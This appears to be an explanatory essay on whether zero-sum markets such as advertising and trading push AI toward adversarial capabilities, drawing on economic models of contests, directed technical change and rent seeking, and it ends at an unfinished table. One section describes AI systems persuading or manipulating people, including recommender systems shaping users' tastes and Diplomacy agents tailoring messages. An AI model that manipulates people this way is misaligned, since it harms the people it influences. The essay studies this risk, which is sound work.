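# Does early funding of AI in zero-sum competitive markets select for adversarial capabilities?

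## What is a zero-sum market, and what counts as an adversarial capability?

Businesses often buy artificial intelligence (AI) to get ahead of somebody else. An advertiser wants customers who would otherwise go to a rival brand. A trading firm wants to buy a share just before its price rises, from someone who does not yet expect the rise. An online shop wants to know how far a competitor will cut its prices. Some writers on AI worry that early funding from such buyers steers the technology towards abilities that work against other people, so that those abilities mature before others do. The worry is a special case of directed technical change, the economic theory that profit opportunities decide which technologies researchers improve.

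A zero-sum market is a market, or part of one, in which one party's gain is another's loss. Poker among friends is an example, since the players' total winnings equal their total losses. Hardly any real market is purely zero-sum, so a looser term is useful. In a relative-advantage market, buyers pay for a tool mainly because it puts them ahead of rivals or counterparties (the people on the other side of a deal), whether or not total value also grows. Economists similarly distinguish surplus creation, making new value, from surplus appropriation, capturing value that others have made.

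Advertising both informs buyers and moves them between firms, and economists have argued for a century about the proportions. The Cambridge economist Alfred Marshall distinguished constructive advertising, which tells people that a product exists, where to find it and what it does, from combative advertising, whose repetition serves mainly to move buyers from one firm to another. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003) begins its account of the modern debate with this distinction. Marshall's rough test was whether the expense would make sense for a firm without strong rivals. A shop's lifts and good street frontage pass this test, but Marshall warned that "eager rivalry often causes them to be carried to an excess" (quoted in the blog post *the case for and against advertising*, 2012).

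Later economists disagreed about whether advertising raises or lowers prices. In the persuasive view, it changes tastes and builds loyalty, so buyers care less about price and prices rise. In the informative view, it tells buyers about their alternatives, so they care more about price and prices fall. Bagwell reviewed fifty years of evidence and concluded that neither view holds in every setting. Most economists now side with advertising's defenders most of the time, according to the economics reference site Econlib. The zero-sum label fits only the combative part of the industry.

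Trading is just as mixed. A dealer who is always ready to buy lets a pension fund sell today instead of next week. Traders call this service liquidity, and the dealer's margin pays for it. The same dealer may also notice that someone else's offer is out of date and accept it. The dealer's profit is then the other side's loss, apart from any benefit to the public from having the price corrected a little sooner.

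### A contest with numbers

Gordon Tullock, an American economist, introduced the standard model of spending for relative advantage in 1980, and economists still apply it to lobbying, elections and research races. Two firms compete for a prize, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of the total spending. Let the prize be 100, say a year's profit from a fixed pool of customers. If the firms spend G₁ and G₂, the first firm expects to make

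100 × G₁ / (G₁ + G₂) − G₁.

One more unit of spending raises the firm's expected winnings by 100 × G₂ / (G₁ + G₂)². The firm keeps spending until that gain falls to 1, the cost of the unit. For two equal firms, this means 100 / 4G = 1, so each spends 25. Each then has an even chance of the prize, worth 50, which leaves an expected 25 after costs. Together they spend half the prize. If neither spent anything, each would expect to keep 50, but then either one could take the whole prize by spending 1. The total spent rises with the number of rivals. Corchón's *The theory of contests* derives a general formula by which ten equal firms would spend 90 of the 100.

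Now suppose a new tool doubles the effect of every unit a firm spends. If both firms have it, the twos cancel in the formula, so spending, chances of winning and profits stay the same. If only firm A has it, Corchón's solution for unequal contests gives the middle row below.

| Who has the tool | Each firm spends | Chance of winning | Expected gain after spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 | 1/2 each | 25 each |
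| Firm A only | 22.2 | A 2/3, B 1/3 | A 44.4, B 11.1 |
| Both | 25 | 1/2 each | 25 each |

Suppose the tool costs 10. A does better by buying it whether B goes without (34.4 against 25) or buys it too (15 against 11.1). B faces the same choice, so both buy at this price, as they would at any price below about 13.9. Each ends up with 15 instead of 25, and the seller collects 20 for a product that leaves the two firms level, as they were before. The main economic concern is that a relative-advantage market can pay developers well for a tool that is worth nothing to its buyers taken together.

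The cancellation depends on the formula. Corchón lists other contests in which the outcome depends on the gap between the two efforts rather than their ratio. In those contests, a tool that doubles both efforts also doubles how much an extra unit of effort changes the gap, so it changes the contest. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, object that in Tullock's formula, extra effort by whoever is ahead always makes the other side's next unit less effective. They built a contest in which it can make that unit more or less effective, and they argue that in a research race where knowledge leaks easily, the leader's spending makes the trailing side's spending more productive. Corchón's general model also lets the prize grow with effort, as when two brands' advertising brings new customers to both. In that case, a tool that both firms have creates value.

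### Persuasion, exploitation and opponent modelling

An adversarial capability is an ability used to gain at another party's expense. "Adversarial" describes the use because the same ability can also serve good ends. A doctor who talks a reluctant patient into taking a medicine and a swindler who talks the same patient out of their savings use much the same skill. To judge whether a use came at someone's expense, we can ask whether that person would have been better off without it, a test of harm discussed in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023). This test is hard to apply because people also change their minds without AI, so it is difficult to know what would have happened otherwise.

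Persuasion means changing what a person believes or chooses by communicating with them. An experimenter can measure it by recording people's opinions before and after a conversation and comparing the change with that of people who talked about something else. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, define AI persuasion in nearly the same way and leave out intent, because a system can shift beliefs that its designers never meant to change. Manipulation is a narrower and more contested idea. Carroll and colleagues treat covertness as one mark of it, since people generally know when someone is trying to persuade them but may not know when they are being manipulated.

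*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) models persuasion as choosing from a stock of facts so that a listener's belief in a claim reaches a chosen threshold. Wojtowicz proved that deciding whether such a selection exists is NP-complete. Checking a proposed selection is quick, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, because each added fact can change the meaning of all the others. This is a worst-case result, and Wojtowicz notes that some persuasion, such as cherry-picking from noisy data, is easy. The quick check also assumes that the persuader knows how the listener will react to each selection, which a real persuader has to find out.

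Exploitation means profiting from another party's mistakes, ignorance or slowness. It is simplest to measure in games. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each option at random a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent. If the opponent plays rock half the time and splits the rest evenly, a player who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average profit of a quarter of the stake per round. The amount of exploitation is this profit minus the safe strategy's profit, which is zero. In a market, it is the part of a firm's profit that would disappear if the other side had been as quick or as well informed.

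Opponent modelling means predicting what another party knows, wants or will do, in order to act on that prediction. In the example above, it means noticing that the opponent favours rock. An observer can score it separately by how often the predictions come true. It is a different skill from playing well in general. Burtell and Woodside describe two agents that Meta built for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances. One learned by self-play, competing against copies of itself. It beat people in a two-player version but did very badly among bots that had learned from human games. The other, Cicero, predicted what the human players intended and tailored its private messages to those intentions. It came first in an eight-game online tournament against 21 people.

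### What training rewards, and what a system then does

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. The training objective is the quantity that training pushes up or down, which here is the error in those predictions. Post-training is what developers do next to turn the text predictor into a usable assistant. They show the model examples of good answers, collect people's ratings, and use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to the reward. Verifiable rewards are those a computer can check by itself, such as a passed software test or a valid proof. Other rewards depend on how people respond, such as with a click, a purchase, or a thumbs-up.

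A system whose reward depends on people may have an incentive to influence them. Carroll and colleagues define a system as having an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward during training. For example, a recommender system, which picks the next video or post for a user, may get more reward by making its users' tastes easier to predict. They also note that a model can learn to manipulate people without such a reward or a paying customer. Internet text contains many examples of people persuading and manipulating each other, and a model that learns to imitate the text learns some of that behaviour too.

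A system with an incentive to behave a certain way may still not do so, because it may have had too little data or training to discover the behaviour. This is one reason to distinguish capability, what a system can do, from disposition, what it tends to do. An experimenter can test capability by asking the model to persuade as well as it can and measuring the effect, and can test disposition by giving it an ordinary job and counting how often it uses pressure or deceit unasked. A model that could write an excellent fraudulent letter but refuses to has the capability without the disposition, while one that often flatters users but does it badly has the disposition without the capability. Paying customers might change either one, and evidence about capability does not settle questions about disposition.

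### From demand to capability

The claim about early funding is a causal chain in which demand leads to research effort, effort produces a technique, and the technique becomes part of a general capability. For example, shops want advertisements that sell, so an advertising platform hires engineers to predict who will click on what. The engineers find a better prediction method, and other developers use it in systems unrelated to advertising. Each step can fail. Advertisers can spend their money on airtime and celebrities instead, the engineers may find nothing new, or the method they find may be useful only for advertising.

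People who make the claim can mean three different things by it:

- The effort claim is that zero-sum and relative-advantage markets take a larger share of AI research effort than other uses do.
- The timing claim is that persuasion, exploitation and opponent modelling mature before other capabilities.
- The carry-over claim is that what these markets build finds its way into general-purpose systems.

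Any of these claims could be true without the others. If trading firms hired a large share of the best researchers and kept everything they found secret, the effort claim would be true and the carry-over claim false. The timing claim could be true even if demand had no effect, if capabilities mature in order of how easy they are to train. When an ability is both lucrative and easy to train, as persuasion may well be, it is hard to tell whether demand or ease of training explains its timing.

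An influential early statement of the worry, a 2021 LessWrong post on the risks of AI persuasion, relied on that combination. Companies had spent roughly $400 billion on digital advertising in 2020, and a small percentage of that would pay for major research projects. Marketing copy was already among the main uses of language models, and the author expected this to draw developers towards abilities that help with marketing. The author also argued that persuasion would be relatively easy to develop, because it takes only a short conversation and feedback is cheap. At $20 an hour, $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute chats with people who then report their opinions. The author gave a 15% chance that highly persuasive AI would be feasible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, and 30% for a companion bot with about as much influence as a charismatic partner,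 but admitted that the figures were largely invented.

*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had raised a similar but milder concern a year earlier. Kokotajlo expected the tools and people's defences against them to improve gradually, with some damage to society's collective reasoning but no collapse. Burtell and Woodside were more pessimistic. They put total advertising spending in 2021 above $700 billion, about 0.75% of world output, and thought it easy to imagine an agent with Cicero's skills working in business consulting or electoral politics, which is a version of the carry-over claim. All of these writers focused mainly on persuasion and paid little attention to traders or to sellers competing on price.

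The 2021 post also identifies a weakness in the argument from demand. A rich industry with an obvious use for a technology may not be the one that builds it. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, came from the AI company DeepMind, although the pharmaceutical industry is huge and had strong reasons to want it.

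## Does demand decide which way a technology develops?

AlphaFold is only one case, but economists have found across many industries that inventors tend to work where profits are higher, though estimates of how strongly they respond to profit vary widely. The idea goes back to the economist John Hicks, who argued in 1932 that when an input to production becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. In 1966 Jacob Schmookler added market size, arguing that people invent mainly for gain and so invent most where they can sell most. The formal models of the 1960s assumed a rule for the direction of invention, and their results depended on it. From 1998 onwards, Daron Acemoglu and others instead built models in which researchers choose a field by comparing profits. In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), Acemoglu recounts this history and extends the model to examine when profit leads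 researchers in the wrong direction.

### A model with two fields

The economy in the model has two fields of technology, such as clean and dirty engines, and a fixed number of scientists. Each scientist picks the field that pays better. N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of machines that scientists have invented in each field, used as a measure of how advanced the field is.

A scientist who invents a machine owns the right to sell it. Imitators can copy it at a higher cost, which limits the price to the production cost plus a markup, μ. The profit on each machine, π, is therefore the markup times the production cost times the number sold. The scientist's reward for working in a field is

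η × N^δ × π,

where η is how easy research in that field is and δ is how much past progress there helps further progress. Scientists move between the fields until the rewards are equal.

Several things raise or lower that reward:

- Stronger demand for the field's product raises it.
- A larger workforce using the field's machines means more sales, but also more output and so a lower price for what the machines make. The sales effect wins if σ, the ease with which the economy can substitute one field's workers for the other's, is above 1. With σ at 2, doubling the workforce raises the field's relative reward by 41%.
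- Expensive inputs lower it, again if σ is above 1. Dearer petrol makes petrol engines less worth improving.
- A higher markup earns more on each sale but reduces sales. The first effect usually dominates.

If n is N₂/N₁, the second field's lead over the first, Acemoglu's equations reduce to a relative reward of A × n^(δ − 1/σ), where A combines everything in the list above with the relative ease of research. The exponent includes −1/σ because a more advanced field produces more, which lowers the price of its product.

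### When profit points the wrong way

Acemoglu compares the market's choice with that of a planner who can move scientists between fields but cannot change prices. The planner counts harm to third parties, τ, which scientists ignore. The planner's preferred n, divided by the market's n, is

[(μ₁/μ₂) × (1 + μ₂)/(1 + μ₁) × (1 − τ₂)/(1 − τ₁)]^(σ/(1 − δσ)).

Market size, input prices and ease of research have dropped out because they affect both choices equally. In this model, research is misdirected only if one field has higher markups than the other or does more uncounted harm. For the argument about AI, this means that hundreds of billions of dollars in advertising sales do not by themselves show that research is misdirected.

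Relative-advantage markets could easily cause such harm. Acemoglu's examples of harmful externalities include "defensive innovations" that established firms make to stop rivals gaining market share. The contest tool described earlier, which sold for 10 to each of two firms and left neither ahead, is an extreme case. All of its private value came from the rival's loss, which corresponds to a τ of 1, so the planner would want no research on it.

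The exponent magnifies small differences. For industrial automation, Acemoglu puts the uncounted harm to displaced workers at 7% and the exponent at about 2.8. Since (1 − 0.07)^2.8 is about 0.82, the best ratio of automation to other technology is about 18% below the market's.

### Head starts that last and head starts that fade

The parameter δ produces path dependence, meaning that past progress in one direction makes further progress in that direction easier. At δ = 0, research in each field benefits equally from discoveries in both fields, but as δ approaches 1, it benefits only from discoveries in its own field.

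Suppose σ is 2 and the two fields are identical, so that A is 1, except that an early grant has given field 2 twice as many inventions as field 1. If δ is 0.2, the relative reward in field 2 is 2^(0.2 − 0.5), or 0.81. Scientists earn more in field 1, so they move there and field 2 loses its lead. If δ is 0.8, the relative reward is 2^(0.8 − 0.5), or 1.23. Scientists then move to field 2, and its lead grows until nobody works on field 1.

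When δσ is above the threshold of 1, early money has more effect than late money. A funder who wants to draw scientists back to field 1 must offer 23% more than the market does when the lead is two to one, and twice as much when it is ten to one. A temporary push can also have permanent effects. *Power Couple?* (2026), a paper on AI and renewable energy, describes a 2012 climate model by Acemoglu and others in which good policy can turn research towards clean technology, and the shift lasts after the policy is relaxed.

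Below the line, an early grant gives a field only a temporary lead, while continuing demand gives it a lasting one. If buyers always pay 10% more for work in field 2, that field settles 21% ahead when δ is 0 and 37% ahead when δ is 0.2 (still with σ at 2). A temporary lead may be enough for the timing claim, which is only that adversarial capabilities mature first.

Acemoglu estimated both parameters from data on patents and medical articles. The table gives the results for changes over five years.

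| Technologies compared | δ | σ | δσ | Socially best ratio ÷ market ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation against other technology | 0.23 | 1.69 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Curative against preventive medicine | 0.07 | 1.10 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Fossil-fuel against clean energy | 0.19 | 2.73 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

In all three cases δσ is well below 1, so early leads fade. The last column is less certain because it also depends on rough estimates of harm and markups, and Acemoglu asks readers to treat it with "ample caution". The energy figure counts only climate damage within the United States. Including worldwide damage brings the best ratio close to zero.

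Factors other than knowledge can also lock in a technology. *Power Couple?* describes older research that attributes fossil fuel lock-in to infrastructure, regulation, skills and sunk investment, none of which δ measures.

### Do inventors respond to demand?

Testing whether demand causes invention is hard because a good invention creates its own demand. The best studies use changes in demand that inventors did not cause.

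Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the ageing of the American baby boomers to test how market size affects the development of new drugs. They worked out which age groups used each category of drug, then calculated how each market would have changed from shifts in population and income alone. As the boomers aged, fewer new drugs arrived for the young and more for the middle-aged. A 1% increase in potential market size led to roughly 4% more new drugs, excluding generics, and 4–6% more drugs with entirely new active ingredients. Companies seemed to anticipate the changes, adjusting their research 10 to 20 years ahead.

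Other researchers have found much weaker effects. In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014) used worldwide drug sales and isolated the part of demand that came from national income and deaths from each disease. They found that a 1% larger market brought only 0.23% more new drugs, or one new drug for every $2.5 billion of extra revenue. They call Acemoglu and Linn's 4% figure markedly higher than the rest of the literature, where 0.5% is more typical. Some of the gap comes from definitions. Acemoglu and Linn measured potential demand, and they estimate that a 1% rise in potential demand goes with a 4% rise in actual sales. Measured by sales, the two estimates are roughly 1% and 0.23%, which is still a large disagreement.

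In the car industry, customers' fuel bills and firms' past research both influenced what firms invented. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) followed 3,412 companies and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005. Firms faced different fuel prices because they sold in different countries, with different fuel taxes. When a firm's fuel price was 10% higher, it filed about 10% more patents on clean vehicles (electric, hybrid and hydrogen) and 5–6% fewer on combustion engines. A 10% larger stock of combustion patents went with 5–6% more new combustion patents but only 1.4% more clean ones. Firms also did more clean research when their inventors worked in countries where other firms were doing it. Public subsidies for clean research had no detectable effect, which surprised the researchers.

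Wages have a similar effect on automation. *Induced Automation Innovation* (Hémous, Olsen and colleagues, 2024) found that when low-skilled workers at a machine maker's customers became 1% more expensive, the maker's automation patents rose by 2–5%. Its other machinery patents did not respond, so the wage rise did not simply encourage invention in general. Acemoglu cites an example from the American Civil War, when the Union navy cut off Britain's supply of American cotton. Mills turned to Indian cotton, which their spinning machines could not handle. Patents for spinning machinery surged, while those for weaving did not.

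These studies count patents and products, which come late in the process. The evidence on basic research supports the demand theory less. Medicare Part D, a subsidised drug programme for elderly and disabled Americans, greatly expanded the market for their medicines. According to a study that Dubois and colleagues review, early-stage clinical trials rose by 2.8% for each 1% of market growth. But Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, in *Market Size and Research*, found no causal effect on biomedical research in the programme's first decade. Similarly, Acemoglu reports that when US policy enlarged the market for six vaccines, trials became 2.5 times as likely but patents did not increase, perhaps because the necessary knowledge already existed. Demand seems better at turning known science into products than at producing new science. If AI is similar, advertisers' money might quickly improve advertising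 systems but do little to advance the general techniques they rely on.

### The case for technical opportunity

Many historians of invention give demand a smaller role, arguing that scientists build on each other's work and breakthroughs come where the science is ready. Acemoglu and Linn allow for this in their model, where the rate of new drugs depends on market size multiplied by the number of discoveries per research dollar. A field where research is ten times as productive can therefore produce new drugs as fast as one with ten times the market. If productivity varies enough between fields, it may explain most of the difference in their rates of new drugs, and market size very little. Acemoglu and Linn call this an empirical question.

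Their estimates, like the others above, do not fully answer it. They measure how much invention changes when demand changes, not how much of the gap between two fields is due to demand. Demand could affect every field while technical difficulty still decided which matured first. For AI, the corresponding rival explanation is ease of training.

Research can also produce something other than what it was meant to, as when work on high blood pressure and angina led to Viagra. One discovery can also serve opposite purposes. Acemoglu mentions the chemistry of Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch, which led to both cheap fertiliser and mass-produced explosives. When two uses share so much knowledge, paying for one advances the other, and we can predict little from the buyer's purpose about what the technology will be able to do.

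### The wrong kind of AI

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *The Wrong Kind of AI?*, applied the theory of misdirected research to AI, though their complaint is about automation rather than persuasion or trading. They see AI as a platform that developers can take in many directions, including replacing workers in existing tasks and creating new tasks for people. For example, AI could show teachers how each pupil learns best, and schools would then want more teachers to give individual lessons. They worry most about "so-so" automation, which is just good enough to replace workers but does not bring the large productivity gains that might create demand for labour elsewhere.

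They give several reasons why the market might favour replacing workers. Tax systems in the United States and elsewhere subsidise machines and tax employment. Wages also tend to be higher than what it costs society to have someone do the work, so automating a job saves the employer more than it saves society. Technology companies and their researchers admire automation for its own sake, and those companies fund much university research. Once one approach is ahead, researchers tend to follow it even if another would be more productive.

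Acemoglu and Restrepo concede that they "lack definitive evidence" that money is going to the wrong kind of AI. Their strongest evidence concerns industrial robots, which lowered employment and wages in the American areas most exposed to them. This shows that automation can hurt workers, but not that a better use of the same research effort was available. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) draws on the same argument to ask whether today's incentives will produce the kind of intelligence developers are pursuing.

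Acemoglu's 2023 estimates partly fill the gap for industrial automation, where the misdirection costs about 1% of consumption. They also cover health care and energy, but not advertising or trading, and Acemoglu's separate work on digital advertising does not supply the missing numbers. To apply the formula to advertising or trading, an economist would need to know how much of a targeting or trading tool's profit comes at other people's expense, and how much more an advance in such tools helps the next one than it helps the rest of AI.

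## Does general technical progress favour taking value over making it?

In Acemoglu's model, each kind of machine serves a single field, but a general-purpose technology has many uses. The same language model can help a firm design a better product or work out which of a rival's customers are about to leave. Economists call spending on taking value, rather than making it, "rent seeking". In *Technological Progress and Rent Seeking* (2025), Glode and Ordoñez asked how firms divide their effort when an advance helps with both making value and taking it. In their model, firms respond by moving effort from making value to taking it, even if the advance helps far more with making it.

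### Why better production does not attract effort

Two identical firms each have a fixed amount of effort, such as staff time. Each puts an amount s into making value and the rest, x, into taking value from the other firm. Effort s produces output worth c × y(s), where c is the quality of the technology for making things. Effort x captures a fraction t × g(x) of the other firm's output, where t is the quality of the technology for taking. Both y and g rise with effort, but ever more slowly. The first firm's payoff is

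c·y(s₁) × [1 − t·g(x₂)] + c·y(s₂) × t·g(x₁).

The first term is what the firm keeps of its own output, and the second is what it takes from its rival. Taking only transfers output between firms, but society loses what they could have produced with the effort they put into it.

A firm divides its effort so that the last unit earns the same in either use:

c·y′(s₁) × [1 − t·g(x₂)] = c·y(s₂) × t·g′(x₁),

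where y′ and g′ are the gains from one more unit of effort. The creation technology, c, appears on both sides and cancels. A better c makes a firm's own work more productive, but it also makes the rival's output more worth taking, by the same proportion. The taking technology, t, does not cancel. When t rises, the left side falls, since the firm keeps less of what it makes, and the right side rises, since it can take more. Both changes push effort towards taking.

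### A worked example

Let both curves be square roots and give each firm one unit of effort. The two firms are alike, so s is 1 − x for both, and the condition becomes

(1 − t√x) / (2√(1 − x)) = t√(1 − x) / (2√x).

Multiplying both sides by 2√x√(1 − x) gives √x − tx = t − tx. The tx terms cancel, leaving √x = t, or x = t². The share of effort that goes into taking is the square of the taking technology and does not depend on c. Each firm's output is c√(1 − t²).

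If t doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, the share rises from 9% to 36%. If c doubles too, output rises from 0.954c to 1.6c, where c is the starting value, so it grows by a factor of 1.68 instead of doubling. The table continues the example, with c and t always growing by the same proportion and initial output set to 100.

| Taking technology, t | Effort spent on taking | Output | Output if all effort went into making |
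|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 100 | 105 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 168 | 210 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 175 | 245 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 168 | 280 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 137 | 314 |

Going from 0.6 to 0.8 improves both technologies by a third but does not change output. Further progress makes the firms poorer. Glode and Ordoñez used different curves in their numerical illustration and also found that output falls once both technologies are very good.

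A large shift of effort toward taking can cause only a small loss of output. If an advance makes production ten times better and raises t from 0.3 to 0.4, the share of effort spent on taking rises from 9% to 16%, but output still grows by a factor of 9.6.

The result also depends on everyone getting the technology. Suppose t is 0.3 and only the first firm doubles its c. If the rival does not react, the first firm does best to cut taking from 9% of its effort to 2.4%, because its own work now produces so much more. The rival does best to raise taking from 9% to 28%, because there is now more to take. When both firms have the better technology, these two effects cancel and both firms stay at 9%.

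### When the result fails

Glode and Ordoñez also derived a general condition. An advance can raise both the productivity of an hour spent on an activity and the weight of that activity in the firm's profits. Effort moves towards taking if these two proportional increases add up to more for taking than for making. In the basic model, an equal improvement in both technologies always meets this condition, because it increases the weight of taking in profits and reduces the weight of making.

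The condition can fail when what a firm takes does not depend on what its rival makes. Glode and Ordoñez give the example of a payoff equal to the firm's own output plus what it takes, minus what its rival takes. With this payoff, effort shifts towards making if progress improves making more than taking. In a square-root version that also starts with 9% of effort spent on taking, doubling the technology for making and improving the technology for taking by 50% lowers that share to 5.3%.

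The effect of progress on lawsuits depends on the damages. If damages are so large that a losing firm hands over everything it has, a more productive defendant is a better target, and the original result holds. If damages are a modest fixed sum that any defendant can pay, the payoffs from production and litigation are additive, and progress in production can draw effort away from litigation. How the model applies to a use of AI depends on whether the prize grows with the wealth that other people create. A trader who profits from other people's orders earns more when there is more trading, and high-frequency trading is the model's main application. A contest for a government contract of fixed value is closer to the fixed-damages case.

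The paper presents a theoretical model and does not test it on data about AI. It lists AI and machine learning among the recent advances that have probably helped both activities, and it cites growth in lobbying, patent disputes and the American legal profession. Those trends fit the model but have many other possible causes.

### What the model implies about timing

Glode and Ordoñez take technology as given, so they do not say what inventors will work on. Their model can be roughly linked to Acemoglu's, in which inventors earn more from a field with more users. When the share of effort spent on taking value goes from 9% to 36%, the ratio of takers to makers rises by a factor of 5.7. With Acemoglu's σ at 2, that would multiply the relative reward for inventing tools for taking by about 2.4. Although the two models do not fit together exactly, it is clear enough that more rent seeking means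 a bigger market for adversarial tools.

The order of events in the example gives less support to the worry about early funding. Taking occupies 1% of effort when t is 0.1 and most of it when t is 0.8, so rent seeking grows as the technology matures. If AI followed this path, its first buyers would mostly use it to make things, and relative-advantage uses would dominate later. The example supports a version of the effort claim that applies to mature technology, but not the claim that adversarial capabilities come first.

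### Expertise as an arms race

Firms may also pay for an ability they never use. In *Financial Expertise as an Arms Race* (2012), Glode, Green and Lowery modelled firms that hire experts to value complicated securities. They define expertise as the ability to judge quickly and accurately what an asset is worth when someone offers to trade.

Suppose an asset is worth either 90 or 110 to its seller, with equal probability, and 8 more than that to a buyer. The buyer does not know which and makes a single offer. If the seller does not know either, they accept 100, and the buyer keeps the whole gain of 8.

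Suppose the seller now has experts who identify the right value 70% of the time. After good news, the seller thinks the asset is worth 104 on average and rejects anything lower. If the buyer offers 104, the seller always accepts and the buyer gains 4. If the buyer offers 96, the seller accepts only after bad news, so the buyer gains 8 half the time, or 4 on average. The buyer is therefore just willing to pay 104. The seller earns 4 more than before, even though the seller would accept 104 whatever the experts said. If the experts were more accurate, the buyer would switch to the low offer and the seller would lose this gain, so firms have a reason to stop improving accuracy at 70%.

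Firms in the model are as likely to be buyers as sellers. A firm that is alone in having experts expects to make 6 per trade, while its counterparty makes 2. If both have experts, each makes 4, the same as if neither did, but both have paid for the experts, as in the contest with two equal firms. Glode and colleagues compare this to a divorce in which both sides hire the most expensive lawyers. They also cite a study of American labour arbitration by Ashenfelter and Bloom, which found that a side without a lawyer did much worse against a side with one, but that lawyers made no difference to the outcome when both sides had them.

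The arms race does more harm when markets turn volatile. If the two possible values move apart to 80 and 120, the lowest price an expert seller will always accept becomes 108, which would leave the buyer with no gain. The buyer offers 92 instead, the seller refuses after good news, and half of the trades fail, although every one would have created a gain of 8. Glode and colleagues proved that firms will still buy this much expertise if it is cheap and such jumps in volatility are rare enough. They suggest that this helps explain why banks stopped trading with each other in the 2008 financial crisis.

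Glode and colleagues assume in their model that expertise is useless, so the model does not show that it is. They accept that real experts also match buyers with sellers and help people share risks.

### How much of an expert's pay is captured value?

*The Social Value of Financial Expertise* (Kurlat, 2016) estimates how much of the profit from expertise in two parts of finance is captured value. It uses the ratio, r, of the social value of a little more expertise to its private value. If r is below 1, the last dollar that firms spend on expertise earns them more than it adds to the economy.

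In Kurlat's model, owners sell assets to banks. Some of the assets are worthless, and only the owners know which. A bank with more expertise avoids more of the bad ones, which is its private gain. Society gains in a less direct way. A bank that rejects bad assets has more money for good ones, which pushes up their price and persuades more owners of good assets to sell. The full effect involves several feedbacks, but Kurlat showed that three measurable quantities capture them:

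r = E × (1 − G/V).

G is the fraction of purchased assets that turn out to be good, V is the value banks receive per dollar invested, and E is the percentage rise in good assets traded when banks have 1% more money. G/V equals the price of a good asset divided by its worth to the bank, so the term in brackets is the discount at which good assets sell. A large discount means some owners are turning down very valuable deals, so drawing them into the market does a lot of good.

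Kurlat took the figures for venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, from earlier studies. About 35% of the companies succeeded, the funds' managers earned 26 cents per dollar invested (so V is 1.26), and E was between 0.89 and 1.14. These imply a discount of about 72% and an r between 0.64 and 0.83.

For junk bonds, which risky companies issue at high interest rates, expertise adds much less. Underwriters, the investment banks that vouch for the bonds, earned about 4.6% through fees and first-day price rises, and 9% of the bonds defaulted. The discount is therefore only 13%. Kurlat estimated E at 1.13 from the 1990 collapse of Drexel Burnham Lambert, a bank with over 40% of the market. This gives an r of 0.15, or between 0.09 and 0.26 depending on the years included. The journal version of *The Social Value of Financial Expertise* (2019) puts r at 0.16, using data on bonds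 issued over more than three decades. On these figures, about 84 cents of the last dollar underwriters earn is captured from others.

The estimate depends on Kurlat's assumption that less expert banks accept bad assets by mistake. If they instead overlook good ones, r can be above or below 1, and the three quantities no longer determine it. Drexel's collapse also coincided with a recession, which may itself have affected bond sales. And r covers only the skill of judging assets in a market where sellers know more than buyers, not a bank's other work.

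Even so, a dollar spent on much the same skill seems to do at least four times as much good in venture capital as in junk bonds. The social cost of an adversarial capability depends on where it is used, so the estimates for bonds and start-ups cannot be applied to advertising or high-speed trading.

### The race between AI developers

AI developers also compete for relative advantage. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked 358 model versions from 41 developers on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software makers can switch between AI models by changing a line of code. The typical leading model lost half its revenue share within twelve weeks of its initial launch period and 96% within a year, even though the model itself had not changed. Newer models from rival developers took about four fifths of the lost share.

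A better model benefits customers by more than they pay for it, so developers' heavy spending to take customers from each other may be less wasteful than it looks. Zhang and colleagues compared this extra benefit, which the developer does not capture, with business stealing, the profit that rivals lose. If developers set prices to maximise current profit, the ratio of business stealing to the uncaptured benefit depends only on market shares. Late in the data, three large developers each had about 27% of the market, and other options, including free-to-download models, had 19%. A large developer that improves its model draws customers from the other 73% of the market. Its two large rivals hold 54 percentage points of that, so the ratio is 54/73, or 0.74.

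Since the ratio is below 1, developers invest too little in capability. By this estimate, an ideal planner would value a small improvement 17% more than the developer does. Other assumptions about prices and profit margins gave ratios from 0.15 to 0.89, also below 1. The comparison holds rivals' strategies fixed. A simulation in which rivals respond to each other led to the same conclusion, but it had stable solutions only for some costs of releasing a model.

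Zhang and colleagues studied the developers of AI, while Glode and Ordoñez studied the firms that use a technology, so both findings can be true. Developers may build less capability than their customers need, while those customers use too much of it to take value from each other. A subsidy for AI development would then reduce the first problem but worsen the second. Glode and Ordoñez warn that subsidies for productive activities can backfire in this way.

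However, the two findings are not fully independent. Zhang and colleagues infer a model's value from what buyers choose and pay, and a buyer will pay for an advantage over a rival as readily as for a better product. A study of this kind could value the tool in the earlier contest at nearly 28, or 13.9 for each buyer, although it was worth nothing to the pair. Seventeen per cent is a narrow margin for this kind of error. If a typical improvement in AI harmed third parties by more than 17% of the developer's gain, developers would be investing too much.

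The size of that harm depends on what buyers do with the models. On OpenRouter, programming accounts for about half of the classified use. Customers also abandon old models fastest in programming, where a leading model's share halves in nine weeks, compared with seven months in role-play, where users chat with fictional characters. A developer on this marketplace therefore loses most by falling behind at writing software. Some of that software may serve advertisers and traders. The data also leave out large companies with negotiated contracts and the developers' own chat apps.

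## Who paid for AI first, and what did they buy?

Banks and card companies were among the first businesses to buy machine learning, the kind of AI that learns from examples. They mostly wanted to process paperwork more cheaply and reduce theft. Governments had been paying for research since the 1950s, and advertisers became major customers only in the 2000s.

| Period | Who paid | What they bought | Was the use zero-sum? |
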